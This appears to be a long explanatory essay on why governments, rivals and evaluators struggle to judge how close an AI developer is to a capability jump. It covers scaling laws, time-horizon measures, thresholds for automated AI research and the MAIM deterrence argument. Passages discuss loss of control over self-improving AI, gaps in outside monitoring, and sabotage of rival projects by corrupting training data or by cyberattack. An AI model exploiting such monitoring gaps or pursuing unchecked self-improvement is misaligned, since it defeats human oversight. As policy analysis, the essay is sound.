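# Why outsiders cannot easily tell how close a rival is to an AI capability jump

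## What outsiders are trying to estimate, and why

A capability jump is a gain in what an AI developer's systems can do that is large and fast enough to shift the balance between rivals. A government that expects a rival to make such a jump has reason to fear for its own security, so it wants to know how far the rival's project is from the threshold, the level of ability at which the rival's AI would become dangerous to others. The estimate can be in months or in the extra computing power the project still needs.

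Intelligence services try to estimate for governments how close an AI project is to a capability jump, and rival developers do the same because they compete with the project. Independent evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, do it partly to check what companies say about themselves. All of them want to know about the project's frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time and include models the developer has built but not released. No outsider sees everything the developer sees, and developers themselves are unsure how to interpret much of it.

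### How a developer makes a frontier model

A model is an artificial neural network, which uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Its behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these weights, and it takes chips, data and a method. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, notes that the largest models now take more than ten billion times as much compute to build as those of 2010.

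In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training software then changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions the network has learned grammar, facts and programming, since all of these help to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one process produces.

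Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. It is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(right token, given the earlier ones)

A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's scores: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI follows the usual convention (natural logarithms, averaged per token), the typical probability of the right token rose from roughly 37% to 47% across these models. That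 increase looks small given the gain in ability that came with it, which is partly why it is hard to infer ability from the score.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems, the software rewards successful attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever worked. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Since late 2024 developers have also let models use more compute to reason before they answer. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes a model's abilities harder to establish, because a model can do many tasks with a lot of reasoning that it fails with only a little.

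Two developers with identical chips can still end up with very different models because their algorithmic efficiency differs. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a unit of compute, given its methods and data.

### From chips to a date

To estimate how far a rival is from a capability jump, outsiders have to relate its compute to its models' abilities, and then to time. Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so a developer with methods three times as efficient gets from one chip what another gets from three. More effective compute lowers pretraining loss, regularly enough that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. Lower loss brings new abilities, and reinforcement learning adds to them. The threshold for the jump is some ability or set of abilities. The rate of progress converts the remaining distance into time. For example,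 a project that needs a hundred times more effective compute and gains a factor of ten each year is two years away.

Each step in the estimate adds error, and the errors compound. An analyst who could be wrong by a factor of two about a rival's compute and by a factor of three about its efficiency could be wrong by a factor of six about its effective compute. Estimating ability from effective compute adds further error.

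Compute is the easiest part to count from outside, and it is a useful but incomplete guide to capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. But even with a correlation that high across models of very different sizes, performance can still differ considerably between two rivals of similar size, which is the comparison a government usually cares about. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its R1 model for considerably less money than American frontier models cost and attributed the savings to its algorithms, among other things.

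The next quantity in the chain, pretraining loss, can start to fall much faster without the public noticing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates, with all losses measured on the same text from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, nine months bring a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old one, and the public learned of the change only when OpenAI released the figures in November. Outsiders also cannot directly compare one company's loss with another's because, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) explains, developers cut text into tokens differently and train on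 different data, and both choices affect the score.

The connection between loss and ability is looser still. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The same pattern holds over a longer period. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An outsider who obtained only OpenAI's loss figures would have concluded that the company was making very little progress.

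Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a rival could cross that threshold while its pre-training loss stayed flat. Even when a developer defines a threshold in advance, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could conclude only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed it, despite drawing on extensive private data.

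The last link, from distance to time, requires a rate of progress. METR estimated that by October 2026 the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) gives METR's margin of error as anything from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. A distance that would have taken 24 months at the old pace would take 12 months at double the pace, with a range of 8 to about 18 months given the margin of error.

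### Who can see what

That figure came from about the best view any outsider has had. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed employee surveys, staffing, training compute, and performance data for released and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

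Readers of the published version saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers reported significant uncertainty about how to put it together. Company statements can hide that doubt. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company did exceed that factor.

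Rival developers have no such access, but they know how these models are built. They can test a competitor's released models at length and compare them with their own, whose cost and training they know exactly. They mostly lack the competitor's internal measurements. Kaplan says that laboratories rarely share loss data, and Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's took some thought because it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, so two leading developers have now made public one part of the evidence that outsiders need.

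Intelligence services are best at finding buildings and hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images easily reveal undeclared datacentres. They also think that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. AI Frontiers is less confident. It says Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, whose security it calls lax, although Chinese firms give away some information by releasing their models openly. There are also many laboratories to watch, some with several sites. Some of what matters leaves little to photograph, and Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small datacentre.

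### Why the answer matters

This problem matters beyond analysts because governments might act on the estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues make the main argument that governments would. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts from a state whose rival is racing to build AI far beyond human ability. The rival may keep control of that AI and gain weapons that let it dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of an AI that then endangers everyone. Either outcome threatens the first state's survival, so it has a motive to stop the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI, a process they call "intelligence recursion". They imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this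 sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a state that waited for proof might act too late to stop the project.

The next step in the argument is that sabotage is fairly easy. A state can begin with espionage and move on to covert interference, for instance by bribing or blackmailing insiders to corrupt the training data. It can then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and in the extreme case to missiles. Protection is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground takes three to five times as long. A state that understands this should expect rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and so should not make one. Whether such a standoff would be stable is disputed.

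Under MAIM, a state has to act on its judgement of what a rival's AI project is about to become, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The state's belief about how close the project is therefore triggers the sabotage, and that belief can be wrong. Pruet and colleagues note that a government is less likely to strike first if it believes it still has time to respond. In their example of two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI, the weaker nation loses more by attacking than by waiting if ability grows gradually with resources. If ability arrives abruptly and brings a decisive advantage, the incentive to attack first becomes much stronger. The weaker side therefore needs to know both where its rival stands and how suddenly the final gains will come.

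An estimate of how close a rival is can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a judgement that a rival is close when it is not. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington starts carrying out its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. A missed warning is a failure to see that a rival is close. In the second scenario, the chips give no useful signal, and American spy agencies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture (a different basic design for the network) until China has superintelligence.

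Unless its evidence improves, a state can make one mistake less often only by making the other more often. If it sabotages a rival at the first suspicious shipment of chips, it will seldom miss a real bid for dominance, but it will sometimes mistakenly attack an ordinary cloud service. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will improve the evidence by giving states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. But they class surveilling rival projects and defining thresholds for escalation among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which are open-ended and can't be settled by purely technical fixes.

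## Deciding which threshold to measure against

An analyst who reports that a rival is six months from a capability jump has to say which threshold counts as the jump. Writers on AI deterrence have proposed several. Some would be crossed too late to serve as a warning, and the most useful one is among the hardest to see.

### The candidates

Superintelligence is the threshold people fear most. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines it as AI that vastly exceeds human capabilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for "vastly" or "nearly all". An outsider would probably notice such a system from its owner's sudden new abilities, but by then it would be too late to stop the system from being built.

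A decisive weapon is a more concrete threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja mention advanced missile defenses, new kinds of drones and comprehensively destructive cyberweapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, gives the example in *Refining MAIM* (2025) of a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. A state would cross this threshold once it could attack a rival without fear of retaliation. Missile defenses need factories and test flights, which satellites have some chance of detecting. A cyberweapon needs neither, and the victim may not learn of it until an attack succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja care less about any one weapon than about the power to develop and field new ones faster than everyone else, so outsiders would again have to judge a rival's research progress.

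Expert-level skill at cyberattack or virology could come sooner, and a developer can test for much of it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Two weeks later, after further tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. A model at the Critical level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

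For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophe. It meets the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise make that possible.

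Outsiders can try tests of this kind on a released model, though the developer's safeguards interfere. With an unreleased model, they mostly rely on what the developer reports, as the public did with Astra in August. Nobody can run the full biological test, since that would mean making the weapon. It is also unclear how much these abilities shift the balance of power between states. OpenAI responded to Astra's result by strengthening its safeguards for release, and a model that customers can rent gives no one a monopoly.

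That leaves automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted kind. It could come before superintelligence and decisive weapons and lead to both. Anthropic gives much the same reason for watching it, saying that it could by itself speed up progress until the other threats develop very quickly. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher under the first of OpenAI's three main goals, so the ambition is public, but outsiders still have to work out how far along a developer is.

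### How Anthropic and OpenAI define automated research

Anthropic will consider its threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in its AI capabilities at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

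Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because these gains multiply, a year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold.

OpenAI's equivalent is the self-improvement category of its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules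 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, so these thresholds may have changed.

The two companies' thresholds are so far apart that a developer whose progress had doubled could have met Anthropic's definition while falling well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Anthropic has also changed its own threshold. In March 2025 it had separate levels for automating entry-level research work and for dramatic acceleration, but it has since dropped the entry-level test from the definition.

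OpenAI and Anthropic also decide differently whether a threshold has been met. Judging by Astra, OpenAI designates a particular model after running evaluations on it. Anthropic can declare its research threshold met based on a forecast, before any existing model has met it, and did so in November 2026.

### A crossing that no one can date

Even insiders could see little in the months before that declaration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures behind Anthropic's August claim to be below 2. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

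On October 26, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But the public cannot check the second, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

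Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes an internal dataset of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Analysts measure a change in slope by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and taking the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. A threshold of 2 is near the middle of both ranges.

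Outsiders see even less of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph.

Even a clear change in the trend's slope would not show what caused it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above trend, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR now guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is very uncertain.

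### How much faster researchers work

Other measures start with the researchers, and the simplest is to ask them how much more productive a model makes them. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, according to the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how exactly the question was worded and how long people spent answering it, and suggests that if Anthropic itself does not take the survey seriously, it should say so.

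METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own estimate of about twofold also rests on self-reports. In a July 2026 note, METR says that both the twofold and the fourfold figures came with strong warnings. A proper experiment would compare researchers with and without AI help, but METR thinks it would be very difficult to get an accurate answer from one.

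Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. In an example from the discussion of his argument, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only do twice as much research, and so would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are using extra code in place of other work.

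It could also mean that much of the extra code is worth little. One commenter describes using AI to test more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and METR's *Notes* include a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automated tests. OpenAI's headline figure also leaves open how much the extra work is worth. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

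In a July note, METR tried to measure results directly by comparing what humans and AI agents achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,400. It then gave six AI agents large budgets. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR rechecked it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but after at most about $3,000 of spending, humans became the better value. METR concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on this problem, though agents working with people might be.

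This method comes closest to defining the threshold clearly. A developer would have automated frontier AI research, by many current definitions, if agents remained better value than humans at every budget and across all of that research. But to check this from outside, a rival would need the developer's costs and results for a huge range of private work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall pace. If AI has doubled progress while compute grew as before, improvements to algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers need compute for experiments too. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally:

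algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling progress takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out sooner and estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold with the company's internal models. These figures cover different models and months, so some of the spread from two to twelve may be real change, but an outsider cannot tell how much.

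### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure avoids self-reports. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time t that a task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

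Here b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, however long the model takes. The best models of March 2025 had horizons of about 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every seven months. Horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long, and models did much worse on messier tasks.

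By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

The difficulty is partly that METR is now running out of suitable tasks. Most tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less, and in February METR (2026) was already close to the limit of an expanded set. Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to be timed doing them first. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work.

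The tasks that models still do badly are also hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models graded philosophical arguments worse than humans did. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and Epoch AI found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is a different kind of task, so a developer could be far ahead on the measured tasks and still be held back by this one.

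The horizon estimates are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the threshold is a working month, about 167 hours, a horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach it in about nine and a half months. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, reaching the threshold could take anywhere from five to fourteen months.

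Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple may not always be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even a precise time horizon doesn't show how long a task an automated researcher must be able to handle.

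### Whether a rival would recognize the moment

A state that wants to deter a rival needs a red line, a stated act or level of progress that would bring a response. MIRI argues that automated research makes a poor red line because each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, and no single step looks like grounds for an attack. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing" in territorial disputes, where an aggressor advances by moves too small to justify a war.

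Drawing the red line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, is also difficult because those abilities come with general progress. A developer that trains a better programming model for ordinary customers probably also gets a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. A red line that caught the dangerous advance would therefore have to catch much of ordinary AI development too. MIRI adds that developers struggle to predict how good a model will be at a particular skill, and that further training and better software around the model can extend its abilities later. It prefers much earlier red lines, such as the concentration of advanced chips.

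Hendrycks and Khoja reply that disruption would clearly be warranted in the extreme case, where a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line, since courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

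The fleet is a good answer to the claim that no red line exists, but an outsider might struggle to spot it. The copies would run on the same kind of chips as a developer's commercial service, so a satellite photograph would not distinguish the two, and a spy would have to find out how much the human staff still decided. A developer could also get much of the benefit without crossing the line. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. Anthropic has since declared its own threshold met while saying that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its researchers, and OpenAI says it wants people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

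Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections could eventually make finer red lines possible. MIRI thinks the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state would first have to make a credible threat over a line it cannot yet monitor. The state could instead threaten other targets, including ones unrelated to AI, but MIRI expects states to resist that as blackmail.

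## How well developers predict their own models

A developer knows which chips, data and methods it is using, and it can test a model throughout training. Outsiders know less, so they will rarely forecast a rival's next model better than the rival can. Developers have become good at predicting pretraining loss, but they are much worse at predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do, which determines whether it crosses a capability threshold.

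### Scaling laws

Training a frontier model costs too much to do repeatedly, so developers experiment on small models first. They train many of them, fit a curve to the losses and extend the curve to the size they have in mind. This curve is a scaling law. In a common version, loss falls as a power of compute towards a floor:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the resulting loss. The exponent b is negative, so more compute means lower loss. The floor c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model could predict every word of a text with certainty.

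Suppose that a is 0.4, b is −0.1 and c is 0.6 (made-up numbers), and that C measures compute in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest model has a loss of 1.00. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 0.92, a hundred times to 0.85, and ten thousand times to 0.76. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor of 0.6, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

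Because the curve is so flat, small errors matter. If b were really −0.11, the loss at ten thousand times the compute would be about 0.745 instead of 0.759. A developer on the original curve would need 2.5 times as much compute to reach 0.745. An analyst who is wrong about a rival's loss by 2% could therefore be wrong about its effective compute by a factor of 2.5.

Leading researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from these curves. In 2020 Kaplan (now at Anthropic) and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), developers had trained several large models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement partly to how researchers had tuned their small models.

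Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how far each step changes the weights. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, and 16 were still too few. With 64, they saw a curve, but it extended poorly to larger models. They needed 256 to get an accurate law. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

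The smallest of these models trains in under an hour on a single chip, so the work is affordable. But an analyst with a handful of test runs could see only noise where a developer with thousands sees a clear trend. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve, even after thorough tuning. A scaling law also assumes that methods stay the same, so it cannot predict when a better method will shift the whole curve. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since February 2026 than its earlier trend implied.

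### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public test of these forecasts is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula above to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of the compute, and used no partial results from GPT-4. OpenAI says the prediction was highly accurate, but it did not publish the size of the error or the constants in the formula.

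OpenAI also predicted an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. For a given set of problems, OpenAI found roughly that

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before training ended. These came from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The published result, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate, and four of the other groups came out almost as well. On the easiest problems GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had predicted.

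The omission of the hardest problems matters more for outsiders than the inaccurate forecast for the easiest ones, because a government that fears a capability jump is mostly worried about things that no existing model can do. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of tries, since a forecaster cannot extrapolate a pass rate from small models that never solve a problem.

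Performance on some tasks was also hard to predict because the trend reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was right, given the odds. The outcome is misleading, as when a bad bet happens to win. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² FLOP of training compute, possibly because larger models choose a tempting wrong answer more confidently. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but GPT-4 reversed it.

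OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. It considered such forecasts important for safety.

### Emergent capabilities and how to score them

An emergent capability is an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, without anyone having predicted it. Wei and colleagues popularized the idea in 2022. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), models below a certain size do no better than chance on such a task, or show no trend. Larger models follow a different curve, so their performance can't be forecast from the smaller ones.

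In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers often create the jump by how they score the task. Suppose a problem has 20 steps that must all be right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 98% about 67%. A researcher who records only complete solutions sees models go from barely able to do the task to usually able within one or two generations, while one who gives credit for each step sees steady improvement from 80% to 98%.

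Lourie and colleagues accept that changing the measure sometimes makes an apparent jump disappear, but they point to other tasks where the jump remains whichever measure researchers use.

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a rival can still be surprised. Much of what governments fear is all-or-nothing in practice. For example, a cyberattack on a power grid that completes 19 of its 20 steps does not turn off the power. Only someone measuring the model's smooth underlying improvement could see the jump coming, which requires knowing the steps and testing the model on each one. The developer can do that with an unreleased model, but a foreign government usually can't.

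The measurements would also have to be precise. For a task with 100 steps, 96% accuracy per step gives a success rate of about 2%, and 98% gives about 13%. An error of two percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore changes the forecast by a factor of nearly eight. Real agents can also notice some of their mistakes and go back, so multiplying the per-step accuracies doesn't give a reliable forecast.

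Repeated attempts can let a developer succeed at a task earlier. If a model has 80% accuracy on each of a task's 20 steps, a single try almost always fails, but 100 independent tries have about a 69% chance of at least one success. One success may be enough to find a software flaw. A rival with a lot of computing power could therefore achieve something that would seem far off if judged by its model's score on single attempts.

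### Predicting tasks from loss and from small models

Since GPT-4, researchers outside the leading companies have checked how often forecasts of ability work. Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped abruptly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

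The results also depended on seemingly minor choices. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to measure loss on some common text. When Lourie and colleagues changed that text from web pages to computer code, they could reverse which training data looked better for a task. They also found that three of the ten tasks they shared with a second study behaved differently there. On a test of common sense, for example, one set of models improved smoothly while the other alternately improved and worsened. The two teams had built their models differently and offered different numbers of answer choices.

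The data behind the 39% come from two academic projects, so the figure may not match a frontier developer's success rate. Lourie and colleagues also think that better techniques might make forecasts more reliable. A developer can work out which of its tests behave predictably and rely on those. An outsider may not know which tests those are, and has less control over the data and methods that can change which tests are predictable.

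None of the 46 tasks required a model to write its own answer. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts for tasks that do. The researchers used versions of Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, saved at various stages of training. Each version attempted 128 grade-school math problems and 128 competition problems. The researchers then tried to predict the performance of the version trained with the most compute, using only versions trained with less.

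On the grade-school problems, forecasts based on compute became reliable only once the lower-compute versions included one that used about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error then leveled off at around 10%, measured on the negative logarithm of the pass rate. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true pass rate of 50% could fall between 47% and 54%, and the forecast for a true rate of 2% could fall between 1.4% and 3%, which is off by as much as half the true rate. Abilities that are just beginning to appear are therefore proportionally harder to predict than those a model already has.

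Extending a curve from one family of models to another is riskier still. The curve fitted to Pythia's single attempts at the grade-school problems levels off at a pass rate of roughly 14%, however much compute a developer adds. A forecaster with only Pythia's results would have expected GPT-4 to score no higher than that, but it scored 92% on the same test. GPT-4 had different training data and methods, was prompted to reason step by step, and had been trained on some of the test's practice problems.

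Schaeffer and colleagues tried another predictor, the probability a model assigns to a correct solution written by a person. The constants in their formula were already stable when they used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and the method needs an existing correct solution, so it could not predict when a model will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

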